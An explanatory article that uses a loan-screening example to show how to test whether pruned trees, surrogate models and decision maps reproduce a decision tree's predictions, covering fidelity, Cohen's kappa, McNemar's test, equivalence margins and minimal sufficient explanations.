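# Testing whether a simplified or visual explanation of a decision tree matches the tree's predictions

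## Decision trees, their pictures and their replacements

A decision tree is a model that sorts a case through a sequence of yes-or-no questions and gives the prediction attached to the end point, or leaf, that the case reaches. Statisticians and computer scientists developed the popular methods for learning such trees largely in parallel around the 1980s. *Decision trees* (Blockeel, Devos and colleagues, 2023), a review of four decades of research, reports that trees, and forests made of many trees, are still among the most widely used tools in machine learning. Trees are attractive partly because a person can follow the computation. Each prediction comes from a fairly short series of simple tests, and software can draw the whole model as a diagram.

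The diagram is often too big to read, though, and many models in use are not trees. People who have to understand or approve a model therefore tend to see a smaller replacement: a tree with branches cut off, a tree sized for one screen, a two-dimensional map, or a second model trained to imitate the first. They then use the replacement to reason about the original model. Whether that reasoning is justified depends on whether the two give the same predictions, which can be measured.

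### How a tree predicts

Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a tree, T, that first tests whether the applicant's income is above 30 (in thousands). If it is, T next tests whether age is above 21. If not, T tests whether debt is above 10. This gives four paths, each ending in a leaf that predicts either "refuse" or "accept". An applicant of 25 with an income of 45 gets the prediction "accept" after two tests, neither of which involves debt, because T tests debt only on the low-income branch. Raschka (2020), in *STAT 451*, a set of university lecture notes, treats each leaf as a rule. The rule for this applicant's leaf is "if income is above 30 and age is above 21, then accept".

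The table below shows the leaves that 200 applicants reach. The last column is for a much smaller tree, R, which tests only income.

| Path through T | Applicants | Prediction of T | Prediction of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up to 30, debt above 10 | 50 | refuse | refuse |
| Income up to 30, debt up to 10 | 30 | accept | refuse |
| Income above 30, age up to 21 | 10 | refuse | accept |
| Income above 30, age above 21 | 110 | accept | accept |

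T divides the space of possible applicants, with axes for income, debt and age, into four boxes, and the prediction is constant inside each box. A tree that predicts a number, such as a house price, works the same way, except that each leaf holds a number, usually the mean value of the training cases that reached it.

### How an algorithm grows and prunes one

A learning algorithm picks the tree's tests using past cases with recorded answers. It usually does this by recursive partitioning, in which it chooses a test, divides the cases by outcome, and repeats the process within each part. The choice is greedy, meaning the algorithm takes whichever test looks best at that step and never revisits the decision.

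"Best" here usually means that the groups are as pure as possible. CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares. The value is zero when all the cases have the same answer and 0.5 when two answers are equally common. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, a doctoral thesis (Marton, 2026), gives an example with 20 invented Titanic passengers, 7 of whom survived. The impurity of the whole group is 1 − (7/20)² − (13/20)² = 0.455. CART tries every useful age threshold and the division into low and high fares. The best test divides the passengers at age 18.5, with 4 below it, 3 of them survivors, and 16 above it, 4 of them survivors. Both groups have an impurity of 0.375, so the test lowers the average impurity by 0.080. No other test lowers it by more than 0.046. CART makes this the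 first test and repeats the search inside each group.

Splitting stops when a group is pure, when no test helps, or when the tree reaches a limit the user has set, such as a maximum depth. The group then becomes a leaf, which predicts the most common class among its training cases. *Decision Trees*, the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, explains how to also read the class shares in a leaf as probabilities. In the finished Titanic tree, two neighbouring leaves both predict death, although 3 of the 8 training passengers in one survived and none of the 7 in the other did.

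Greedy search is fast, whereas finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset perfectly is NP-hard, as Blockeel and colleagues note, so no known algorithm does it in reasonable time for every dataset. But greedy search can miss a better tree, as the 20 passengers show. Fare looked useless as a first test, with an improvement of 0.000 to three decimals, and CART's tree, which has at most three tests on any path, classifies 17 of the 20 correctly. Marton suggests that a less greedy method might have started with fare, and a tree of the same depth that does so can classify all 20 correctly. Among the high fares, the survivors are exactly the passengers aged 45 to 55, and among the low fares, they are exactly those under 18.5 or over 81.5. According to *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026), such losses matter most when the tree has to be shallow, as the trees people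 choose to display usually are.

A tree that grows until every leaf is pure tends to overfit, which means it picks up accidents of its training data. One remedy is to stop early. Another is to let the tree grow and then prune it, replacing a test and everything below it with a leaf that gives the majority answer of the training cases that reach that point. Pruning methods differ in how they choose the branches to remove; a common one applies a fixed penalty per leaf. Removing the fare test above the two "death" leaves in the Titanic tree changes the probabilities but no passenger's predicted class. Pruning can also change many predictions. If most low-income training cases had the answer "refuse" and most of the others "accept", pruning T down to its first test produces R, which changes the prediction for 40 of the 200 applicants.

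### Four things to put in front of a viewer

Someone trying to understand a decision tree T may see the full tree, a reduced tree, a surrogate model or a two-dimensional projection. Only the full tree is certain to give T's predictions.

T's diagram contains every test and every leaf, so anyone who follows it correctly arrives at T's prediction, for these 200 applicants and for any others. However, *Fast Algorithms for Constructing Maximum Entropy Summary Trees* (2014), a paper on drawing trees of any kind, points out that when a huge tree is drawn on a single page or screen, the labels are almost impossible to read and the reader does not know where to look. For a first look at a decision tree, scikit-learn recommends a depth of three.

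A reduced tree is a smaller tree that stands in for a larger one, as R does for T. One can make it by cutting branches or by retraining under a size limit, and the two methods do not always produce the same tree. A greedy algorithm retrained on the same data with a tighter depth limit will normally reproduce the top of the large tree, because it chooses each test without regard to the ones below it. With a fresh sample, the tests themselves may change. According to the scikit-learn documentation, small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree. With either method, a reduced tree's predictions can differ from the original's wherever a missing branch changed the prediction. For R, these cases are the 30 low-income applicants with little debt and the 10 young applicants with higher incomes.

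A surrogate model is a simpler model trained on the original model's predictions to imitate them. The original can be a decision tree, a neural network, or a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees. Craven and Shavlik presented an early example, TREPAN, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). This algorithm queries a trained neural network and builds a decision tree from its outputs.

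A surrogate differs in principle from a simple model of the same data only in being trained on another model's predictions instead of the real outcomes. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) uses the CART algorithm to fit one tree to a random forest's predictions and another to the real outcomes. The first tree is a surrogate for the forest and the second is a competitor, even if they look alike. If a surrogate for T could use only one test, on income, it would be R itself, since T predicts "refuse" for 50 of the 80 applicants on one side of the income threshold and "accept" for 110 of the 120 on the other. A surrogate can differ from its original because a small model may be unable to express everything that a large one does. Mairhöfer and colleagues also caution that a surrogate can agree with the forest's predictions and still reach them through a different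 decision structure.

A projection turns each case, with any number of variables, into a point on a flat picture. If each applicant's dot is coloured by T's prediction, the dots always match T, but the picture shows no predictions for the gaps between them. A decision map fills these gaps. For each pixel, the software computes an artificial case that would belong at that position (the inverse projection), runs the model on it and colours the pixel by the result. *UnProjection* (2021) applies this procedure to several classifiers at once, using paler colours where they disagree.

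Each colour on such a map is the model's prediction for an artificial case, and a real case at the same spot may get a different one. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to standard inverse projections reaching only a fixed, surface-like part of the data space, so a map covers only a small part of what the model does. A flat picture cannot fully show even T, which has three variables. If a map plots income against debt and gives every artificial applicant an age of 40, it has the right colour for all 80 low-income applicants and for the 110 higher-income applicants who are older than 21. The remaining 10, who are 21 or younger, sit in an area coloured "accept", although T's prediction for them is "refuse".

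### Fidelity and error rate

People often conflate the question of whether the picture matches the model with the question of whether a model matches the world.

Fidelity is the share of cases on which the replacement and the original model give the same prediction. R and T agree on 50 + 110 = 160 of the 200 applicants, so R has a fidelity of 80% and a disagreement rate of 20%. The map of income and debt, read as a set of predictions, has a fidelity of 95%. Calculating fidelity requires only the two sets of predictions, not knowledge of whether any applicant repaid a loan. When the predictions are numbers, fidelity is measured by how close they are rather than how often they match. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, calls these comparisons "output faithfulness" and cites 34 works for them.

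Error rate is the share of cases on which a model's prediction differs from the recorded true answer, so the bank now needs to know who repaid. Suppose it lent to all 200 applicants as an experiment, and none of them were among the cases used to grow either tree. "Accept" counts as right for those who repaid and "refuse" for those who defaulted. On the 160 applicants where T and R agree, they are right or wrong together; suppose both are wrong on 16. On each of the other 40, exactly one tree is right. If T is right on 20 of them and R on the other 20, each tree makes 36 errors. Both then have an error rate of 18%, even though switching trees would change the decision for one applicant in five.

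Two models can differ in their errors only where their predictions differ, so the gap between their error rates is never larger than their disagreement rate. If fidelity is 99%, their error rates are within one percentage point of each other. Equal error rates are much weaker evidence of agreement. Whenever two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so two models with error rates of 18% could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 36% of cases. The maximum possible disagreement rises with the error rates, which is one reason to distrust a comparison of error rates on noisy data.

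High fidelity guarantees less about accuracy when predictions are numerical. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. Fit was measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 against the network's outputs. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the surrogate 0.67, and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data 0.78. This is one network on one dataset, but that is enough to refute the assumption that a faithful copy must predict nearly as well as its original. The ordinary linear model is better for forecasting costs, but 0.92 is the relevant figure if the surrogate is meant to describe the network, though it misses much of what made the network accurate.

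A picture of a model should not be more accurate than the model. If T is wrong about the ten young applicants, a good picture of T has to be wrong about them too. Burger (2026) makes the same point about surrogates in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. They may faithfully reproduce the original's errors, so Burger concludes that fidelity and real-world accuracy need separate assessments. The same test cases can be used for both. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* measures the fidelity and accuracy of a simple stand-in model on one test dataset.

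A fidelity figure also depends on which cases are used to calculate it. The 80% for R is an average over this mix of applicants. R agrees with T on 50 of the 80 applicants with incomes up to 30 (62.5%) and on 110 of the other 120 (about 92%). At a branch office with mostly low-income customers, R would therefore agree with T much less than 80% of the time. Burger found a similar pattern with a small neural network and 50 surrogates, each fitted around one point close to the network's decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood of such a point and 0.1094 in its immediate surroundings. The square roots give typical gaps of about 0.23 and 0.33, so the surrogates were less faithful to the network close to the points they were meant to explain.

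## Measuring agreement and comparing errors in pairs

Comparing a replacement with its original means running both on the same cases and counting each combination of predictions. The predictions of the bank's tree T and the one-test tree R divide the 200 applicants into four groups.

| | R predicts refuse | R predicts accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T predicts refuse | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| T predicts accept | 30 | 110 | 140 |
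| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

R and T agree on 160 of the 200 applicants, a fidelity of 80%. In the 40 disagreements, R refuses 30 applicants whom T accepts and accepts 10 whom T refuses, so anyone who mistakes R for the bank's rule will think the bank is stricter than it is.

### Agreement beyond chance

A fidelity of 80% needs to be compared with a baseline, because an explanation that always predicts the same class can have high fidelity when that class dominates. T accepts 140 of the 200 applicants, so a one-leaf tree that accepts everyone would agree with T on 70% of them. If the bank's model accepted 95% of applicants, the one-leaf tree would have a fidelity of 95%, but a viewer would learn nothing from it about who gets refused.

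Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960 for comparing two human raters, corrects for this. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) gives the formula as κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c), where p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_c is the share expected if the raters answered independently, each at its own overall rate. T refuses 30% of applicants and R refuses 40%, so p_c = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The one-leaf tree scores 0, whether its fidelity is 70% or 95%.

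Several published scales put a kappa into words. Silveira and Siqueira list three, and 0.57 is "moderate" on two of them and "intermediate to good" on the third. These labels don't show whether 40 changed loan decisions matter. It is more useful to compare the kappa with the highest value that the totals allow. R refuses 80 applicants and T only 60, so the trees could agree on at most 60 + 120 = 180 applicants, which would give a kappa of 0.78.

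Silveira and Siqueira calculated ten statistics for every possible two-by-two table with up to 68 cases, more than a million tables, and concluded that kappa is unreliable when the cases are concentrated in one or two cells. They prefer Holley and Guilford's G and Gwet's AC1. Neither can replace kappa for judging a picture of a model, however. G is the share of agreement minus the share of disagreement, so it carries the same information as fidelity. Both statistics also give the one-leaf tree a high score for the model that accepts 95% of applicants, 0.90 on G and 0.95 on AC1.

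Kappa can also seem too low. Suppose a model refuses 4 of 200 applicants and its replacement also refuses 4, but they have only 2 refusals in common. Fidelity is 98% and kappa is 0.49. Both figures are correct, because the replacement matches the model for nearly everyone but misses half of the refusals, which may be the only predictions the viewer cares about. Publishing all four counts along with the coefficients is safest.

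Some studies calculate kappa from whether each model was right instead of from what it predicted. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) calls this version error consistency and uses it to compare image-recognition networks with people. Chance agreement then depends on the models' error rates. If T and R each have an error rate of 18%, as in the earlier example, chance agreement is 0.82² + 0.18² = 0.70, and kappa drops to 0.32. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that this version is undefined when both models are perfect and can never be high when their accuracies differ substantially. The kappa calculated from predictions is the relevant one for checking an explanation.

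For numerical predictions, R² already uses a constant prediction as its baseline, so a negative value means the surrogate did worse than that constant. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses R² to measure the fidelity of surrogates.

Averages can also hide weak spots in a tree. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a surrogate tree in which each leaf has its own fidelity, the estimated probability that the original makes the same prediction for cases that land there. R's diagram could show the earlier figures, 62.5% on its "refuse" leaf and 92% on its "accept" leaf, so that a loan officer would know to trust the "refuse" rule less.

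### How much disagreement two error rates allow

Many evaluations report only the two error rates. When there are two classes, one can work out exactly how much disagreement these allow.

Call the error rates e₁ and e₂, and let w be the share of cases on which both models are wrong. With only two possible answers, two wrong models give the same answer, so the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Model 1 alone is wrong on e₁ − w of the cases and model 2 alone on e₂ − w. Adding these gives the disagreement rate:

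d = e₁ + e₂ − 2w

The overlap w is at most the smaller error rate, so the minimum disagreement is |e₁ − e₂|. The overlap is at least zero. If the two error rates add up to more than 1, some errors must coincide, and w is at least e₁ + e₂ − 1. The maximum disagreement is therefore the smaller of e₁ + e₂ and 2 − e₁ − e₂. Geirhos and colleagues derive the same limits in terms of accuracy.

Two models that each have 2% error must agree on at least 96% of cases, but two that each have 30% error may agree on as few as 40%. At 50% error, agreement can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

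With more than two classes, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so the limit of 2 − e₁ − e₂ no longer applies. The sum of their error rates is still an upper limit, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) applies this limit to models whose error rate is at most ε above the best model's error rate, e, and shows that they disagree with the best model on at most 2e + ε of cases. If the best model is wrong on 18% of cases, a model whose error rate is within one percentage point of that could disagree with it on up to 37%.

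These are extremes, and models with similar training often make many of the same mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks of quite different designs were remarkably consistent with one another in their errors. But even a model and its compressed copy can make different mistakes. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with versions of themselves that store the same numbers at lower precision. On Winogrande, a test with two options per question, the model Vicuna-7B and a 6-bit copy both scored 52%, but they were both right on only 29.4% of the questions. Each was right alone on another 22.6%, so they gave different answers to 45.2% of the questions. Kappa was 0.106.

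Both versions scored close to chance on Winogrande, where error rates limit disagreement least. On another test, HellaSwag, the copy scored 48.5% and the original 37.4%, yet kappa was 0.659. Agreement was weaker on Winogrande, even though the two versions had equal scores there.

### Three ways to test paired errors

Researchers use paired tests to decide whether a gap in error rates could be due to chance in the sample. These tests compare two models on the same cases or datasets. Each test starts from a null hypothesis of no difference and produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis were true. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

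| Test | What it compares | Null hypothesis | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test | Two finished models on one set of test cases | The models have the same error rate | The test cases are independent of each other and of the training data |
| Paired t-test over cross-validation folds | Two learning algorithms, retrained several times on one dataset | The mean difference in error is zero | The differences are roughly normal, and independent unless the test corrects for overlap |
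| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Two learning algorithms on several datasets | The differences in score are centred on zero | The datasets are independent, and the differences are symmetric and comparable in size |

McNemar's test is the natural choice for T and R because it concerns the trees themselves. It uses only the discordant cases, which one model gets right and the other wrong. If the models have the same error rate, each discordant case is like the toss of a fair coin. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the exact version of the test with two methods on 20 tasks. Both methods succeed on 7 tasks and both fail on 4. Of the other 9, the new method succeeds on 8 and the old one on 1. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction in nine tosses is 20/512, so p = 0.039.

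For larger counts, a simpler formula can replace the exact test. If b cases favour one model and c the other, the statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) subtracts 1 from the size of the difference between b and c before squaring it, a "continuity correction" that allows for the counts being whole numbers. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 discordant cases and the corrected formula for 25 or more. If there are no discordant cases, it sets p to 1, whether the models were compared on 5 test cases or 5 million, although 5 million would be much stronger evidence that they agree.

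McNemar's test does not measure agreement, even when it is applied to the predictions instead of the errors. For T and R, it would compare the 30 applicants whom only R refuses with the 10 whom only T refuses. The statistic is 10, which is significant, but it shows only that R refuses more people overall. If R had changed 20 decisions in each direction, the statistic would have been 0 at the same fidelity. Silveira and Siqueira consider McNemar's statistic one of the two poorest measures of agreement they studied, because it ignores every case on which the raters agree.

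The t-test over folds compares learning algorithms. In ten-fold cross-validation, one divides the data into ten parts, trains both algorithms on nine, tests both on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set, which gives ten differences in error rate. The t statistic is the mean of these differences divided by its standard error, which the ordinary formula gives as s × √(1/10), where s is the standard deviation of the ten differences. The formula assumes that the ten results are independent, but any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, so the results are correlated and the formula tends to understate the uncertainty.

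In *Inference for the Generalization Error*, published soon after Dietterich's paper, Nadeau and Bengio propose a widely used correction. They replace 1/J, where J is the number of rounds, with 1/J + n₂/n₁, where n₁ is the size of the training set and n₂ that of the test set. For ten folds, this changes 0.1 to 0.1 + 1/9 = 0.211. If the mean difference is 2 percentage points and s is 2.5, the correction lowers t from 2.53, above the threshold of 2.26, to 1.74, below it. The correction assumes that the correlation between rounds equals the share of the data in the test set, which Nadeau and Bengio themselves call a naive guess. Their simulation compared a classification tree with a nearest-neighbour method on 500 samples of 300 letter images. The uncorrected test on repeated random splits rejected true null hypotheses far more often than the intended 10%, while the corrected test stayed close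 to that rate.

In 1998, Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that can run only once. For those that can run ten times, he proposed a new t-test based on five rounds of two-fold cross-validation. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) reviews later studies that found problems with the new test and preferred Nadeau and Bengio's correction. Each round of these t-tests grows new trees, so the result describes the procedures that produced T and R, not the two trees on the bank's screen. McNemar's test does compare those two trees, but it does not measure how much the result would change with other training data.

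To compare two models on several datasets, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences in score by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. Demšar's example compares two versions of the tree-learning algorithm C4.5 on 14 datasets, one with no minimum number of training cases per leaf and one with a tuned minimum. The score is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The ranks in favour of the tuned version add up to 93 and the others to 12. With 14 datasets, the difference is significant at the 5% level if the smaller sum is 21 or less, so the tuned version is significantly better. Because the test uses ranks, a single extreme dataset has limited influence.

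In the same example, the Wilcoxon test discards information about agreement. The difference was zero on two of the 14 datasets, and the test treats these ties alike. On the mushroom data, both versions had a perfect AUC of 1.000, so both ranked every positive case above every negative one. On the lung cancer data, both had an AUC of 0.583, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they could have ranked the patients very differently. *Comprehensive Decision Tree Models in Bioinformatics* (Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues, 2012) used this test to compare default trees with screen-sized ones on about 70 datasets, again by predictive performance and not by agreement.

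### Noise in the true answers

A comparison of T's and R's errors depends entirely on the recorded answers for the 40 applicants they dispute.

Suppose that the 40 applicants on whom T and R disagree are each equally likely to repay or default. Each tree will then be right on about 20 of them, and with an exact 20–20 split McNemar's statistic is 0. Now suppose that T is right on 36 of the 40. The statistic is (36 − 4)² / 40 = 25.6, far above the threshold of 3.84. If both trees are wrong on 16 of the other applicants, as before, T has an error rate of 10% and R has one of 26%. The predictions are the same in both scenarios, so R changes the same 40 decisions and fidelity is 80% in both.

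Mistakes in the records have a similar effect. Suppose T is really right on 36 of the 40, but a clerk reverses a share η of the recorded outcomes at random. T's expected lead over R is then multiplied by 1 − 2η, and the statistic calculated from that expected lead is multiplied by (1 − 2η)².

| Share of answers reversed | Disputed cases on which T appears right (expected) | McNemar's statistic at that split | Fidelity of R |
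|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 25.6 | 80% |
| 20% | 29.6 | 9.2 | 80% |
| 40% | 23.2 | 1.0 | 80% |
| 50% | 20.0 | 0.0 | 80% |

Noise also raises the error rates. Dietterich points out that if a fixed share of the test answers is wrong at random, no algorithm can achieve an error rate lower than that share. With 30% of the answers reversed, even a model that is right about every applicant appears to have an error rate of about 30%, and two models with that rate may disagree on up to 60% of cases. So noise narrows the gap between the error rates but widens the range of possible disagreement between the models.

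The error comparison is still valid as a comparison of accuracy. If nobody can predict whether the 40 applicants will repay, T and R are equally good forecasters, and a bank that cares only about forecasting could use either. But an applicant who asks why the bank turned them down needs a picture of the tree that made the decision.

### Very small datasets

With only 20 applicants in the same proportions, T and R would disagree on 4. Even if T is right on all four, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so no split of the four can give a significant result in McNemar's test at the 0.05 level. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) uses the less conservative mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It would give 0.0625 here, which is still above 0.05.

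The exact test needs at least six discordant cases, all in favour of the same model, to reach significance (p = 0.031). The expected number of discordant cases reaches six with 30 applicants at a fidelity of 80%, and with 120 applicants at 95%. Similarly, with five datasets, the Wilcoxon test's exact two-sided p-value cannot fall below 0.0625, even if one algorithm is better on all five.

Measuring fidelity makes better use of the same 20 applicants. Four disagreements in 20 are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that T and R disagree on at least 7% of such applicants. One can therefore reject R as a close copy of T, even though no comparison of their errors on this sample could be significant.

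However, a small sample cannot establish high fidelity. Suppose another reduced tree matches T on all 20 applicants. If its true disagreement rate is d, the probability of seeing no disagreement in 20 independent cases is (1 − d)²⁰. This equals 0.05 when d is 0.139, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 14%. With no disagreements in n cases, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. It falls below 5% after 59 cases without a disagreement and below 1% after 299.

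### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A non-significant test does not prove that the small model is as accurate as the large one, and even equal accuracy would not prove that the two make the same predictions.

*Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, discusses a test of two classifiers on a dataset about hearing disorders that gave p = 0.622. The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the classifiers perform equally well, so it is not a 62.2% probability that they do, though people tend to read it that way. A high p-value may mean that the difference is small, or just that there were too few cases to detect it. With only 4 disputed applicants, the test could not have found a significant difference, whichever of them had repaid.

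Very large samples cause the reverse problem. Suppose a reduced tree agrees with its original on 99.9% of 100,000 cases. Of the 100 disputed cases, the original is right on 65 and the reduced tree on the other 35. McNemar's statistic is (65 − 35)² / 100 = 9, so the difference is significant, although few viewers would care about it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, notes that with its more than 11,000 paired trials, a conventional test would detect effects far too small to matter.

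The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is larger than a margin m, so rejecting it supports the claim that the difference is smaller. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes the usual procedure for comparing a classifier's performance on two datasets. It uses two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference above m and the other to reject a difference below −m, and both must reject. The margin should be what *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) calls a limit of practical irrelevance, below which a difference has no practical consequence. For classifiers, *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses an accuracy difference of one percentage point, and suggests showing how the result varies with the margin when unsure which margin to use.

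Suppose T and R are each right about 20 of the 40 disputed applicants. The observed difference in error is zero, and its standard error, calculated from the discordant cases, is √40 / 200 = 0.032. The smallest margin at which both one-sided tests reject at the 5% level is 1.645 × 0.032, or about 5.2 percentage points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin its data support, which avoids choosing a margin to suit the result. The data here are too few to show that T and R are equally accurate to within one point, which would take about 5,400 applicants even if the observed difference were again zero.

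Even a study that large would not show that R represents T well. With 5,400 applicants and the same fidelity, the equivalence test would succeed even though the trees would make different predictions for about 1,080 people.

To support a claim of agreement, one has to test the disagreement rate itself. This is simpler than an equivalence test for errors, because disagreement cannot be negative and only an upper limit matters. One decides in advance how much disagreement is tolerable, say 5%, and accepts the replacement only if the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is below that limit. With independent cases, 59 are enough if there are no disagreements, 93 if there is one, and 124 if there are two. R clearly fails, because 40 disagreements in 200 cases give an upper bound of about 25%.

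### Testing without true answers

Fidelity requires only predictions, so the test set can include cases whose outcomes are unknown. Outside an experiment like the one with the 200 applicants, the bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to. For the people it turns away, it can calculate fidelity but not an error rate. A bank with 200 known outcomes may have 20,000 old application forms it can use to compare T and R. With that many cases, the sampling error in the fidelity is well under one percentage point.

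When there are too few real cases, software can generate as many more as needed. State and colleagues mention several methods that train surrogate trees on a "plausible" artificial dataset, often in the neighbourhood of the case to be explained. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos similarly test their surrogates on randomly altered copies of a real case. However, the resulting fidelity is an average over the population the generator produces.

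For T and R, this choice makes a large difference. Suppose we generate applicants by drawing incomes evenly from 0 to 100, debts from 0 to 50 (both in thousands) and ages from 18 to 80, all independently. The trees disagree if income is at most 30 and debt is at most 10, which is true of 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of these applicants. They also disagree if income is above 30 and age is at most 21, which is true of another 3.4%. Fidelity is therefore about 91%, compared with 80% for the bank's real applicants. Drawing debts from 0 to 20 instead lowers it to about 82%. Generating a million applicants would make either estimate very precise, but no closer to the 80% for the bank's real applicants.

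The error can go in either direction. Independent draws also produce people who hardly exist, such as 19-year-olds with very high incomes, and a replacement that differs from the original only on these people may look bad. If the original is a neural network, its predictions for them may be erratic because its training data contained nobody similar. With randomly altered copies, the explanation itself can also change. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that explanations from LIME, which fits a simple model to such copies, can vary significantly with minor changes in the sampling.

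Unlabelled real cases are therefore the better way to enlarge a test, as long as they come from the population in which people will use the explanation and were not used to train the replacement. Generated cases are most useful for finding disagreements that a real sample is too small to contain. If the models disagree on a generated applicant, they do differ, and someone who knows the bank's customers can judge whether such a person is likely to apply. If both models are trees, this search is unnecessary, because software can compare their leaves exactly.

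## The full tree diagram: exact predictions, misleading reasons

A diagram of the whole tree is the simplest explanation to check, because it leaves nothing out and so has a fidelity of 100%. But viewers usually also want to know why the tree refused someone and whether its rules are worth believing, and an exact diagram can mislead them about both.

### Tests that make no difference

Suppose a lender accepts anyone who owns a home (x₁ = 1) or has a guarantor (x₂ = 1). A tree for this rule can test x₁ first, accept if it is 1, and otherwise test x₂. An applicant with a guarantor but no home follows the path "x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1". Someone who takes this path as the reason for the decision will think that not owning a home contributed to it. In fact x₂ = 1 is enough, because the lender would also have accepted the applicant if they had owned a home.

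Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call such a path explanation-redundant because at least one of its conditions can be removed and the rest still guarantee the prediction. The path correctly records the computation, since the tree did test x₁, and is misleading only if read as a list of what the prediction depended on. Izza and colleagues found another example in a tree that a commercial program, Interpretable AI, learned from a textbook dataset about when to play tennis. One path leads to "play" if the humidity is high and the sky is overcast, but the tree predicts "play" on every overcast day, whatever the humidity.

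Pruning does not help, because the tree for "x₁ or x₂" needs every test it has. Testing x₂ first only moves the problem to homeowners without a guarantor. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that the gap can be arbitrarily large. In any tree that correctly computes "x₁ or x₂ or … or x_m", whichever variable is tested first, a value of 1 determines the answer and a value of 0 leaves the same problem with one fewer variable. The longest path that predicts 1 therefore has m conditions, m − 1 zeros followed by a one, although the final condition alone is sufficient.

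Some trees, such as the bank's tree T, have no redundant paths. Without the income condition, T's path "income above 30 and age above 21" would include low-income applicants with large debts, and without the age condition, it would include young applicants with higher incomes. T refuses both groups.

### Finding a minimal sufficient explanation

A minimal sufficient explanation is a set of conditions, all true of the case in question, such that every possible case that meets them gets the same prediction. If any condition were removed, some case that meets the rest would get a different prediction. A case can have several minimal explanations of different lengths, so a minimal explanation is not necessarily the shortest. Finding a minimal explanation is easy, but finding the shortest is NP-hard.

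The 2022 paper gives a simple method that starts with all the conditions on the path and tries dropping them one at a time. After dropping a condition, it walks through the tree from the top. If a test uses a variable that still has a condition, the method follows only the branches that fit it. Otherwise, it follows every branch. If the walk reaches a leaf with a different prediction, the dropped condition was necessary, and the method restores it. If not, the condition stays out.

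Consider a lender that accepts people who have a high income and a steady job, or a guarantor and no debts. Izza and colleagues use a function of this form, and their tree for it tests income first. An applicant with a high income, no steady job, a guarantor and no debts follows a path with all four conditions. The method works up from the bottom of the path:

| Condition dropped | What the walk finds | Result |
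|---|---|---|
| No debts | A "refuse" leaf, for people with debts | Keep |
| Guarantor | A "refuse" leaf, for people without a guarantor | Keep |
| No steady job | Only "accept" leaves | Drop |
| High income | Only "accept" leaves, in the low-income half of the tree too | Drop |

The remaining explanation is "guarantor and no debts". The full path also listed the lack of a steady job as an apparent reason for accepting someone.

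Each walk visits a node at most once, so the running time grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of variables. This is polynomial, and very fast in practice.

The method finds only explanations that use conditions from the path, so it can miss others. Suppose T accepts a 25-year-old applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 5. The path gives a minimal explanation, "income above 30 and age above 21". But "age above 21 and debt up to 10" also guarantees acceptance, at any income, because T checks only debt on the low-income branch and only age on the other. No single path contains both conditions, so a viewer would have to combine two branches to see that this applicant's income made no difference.

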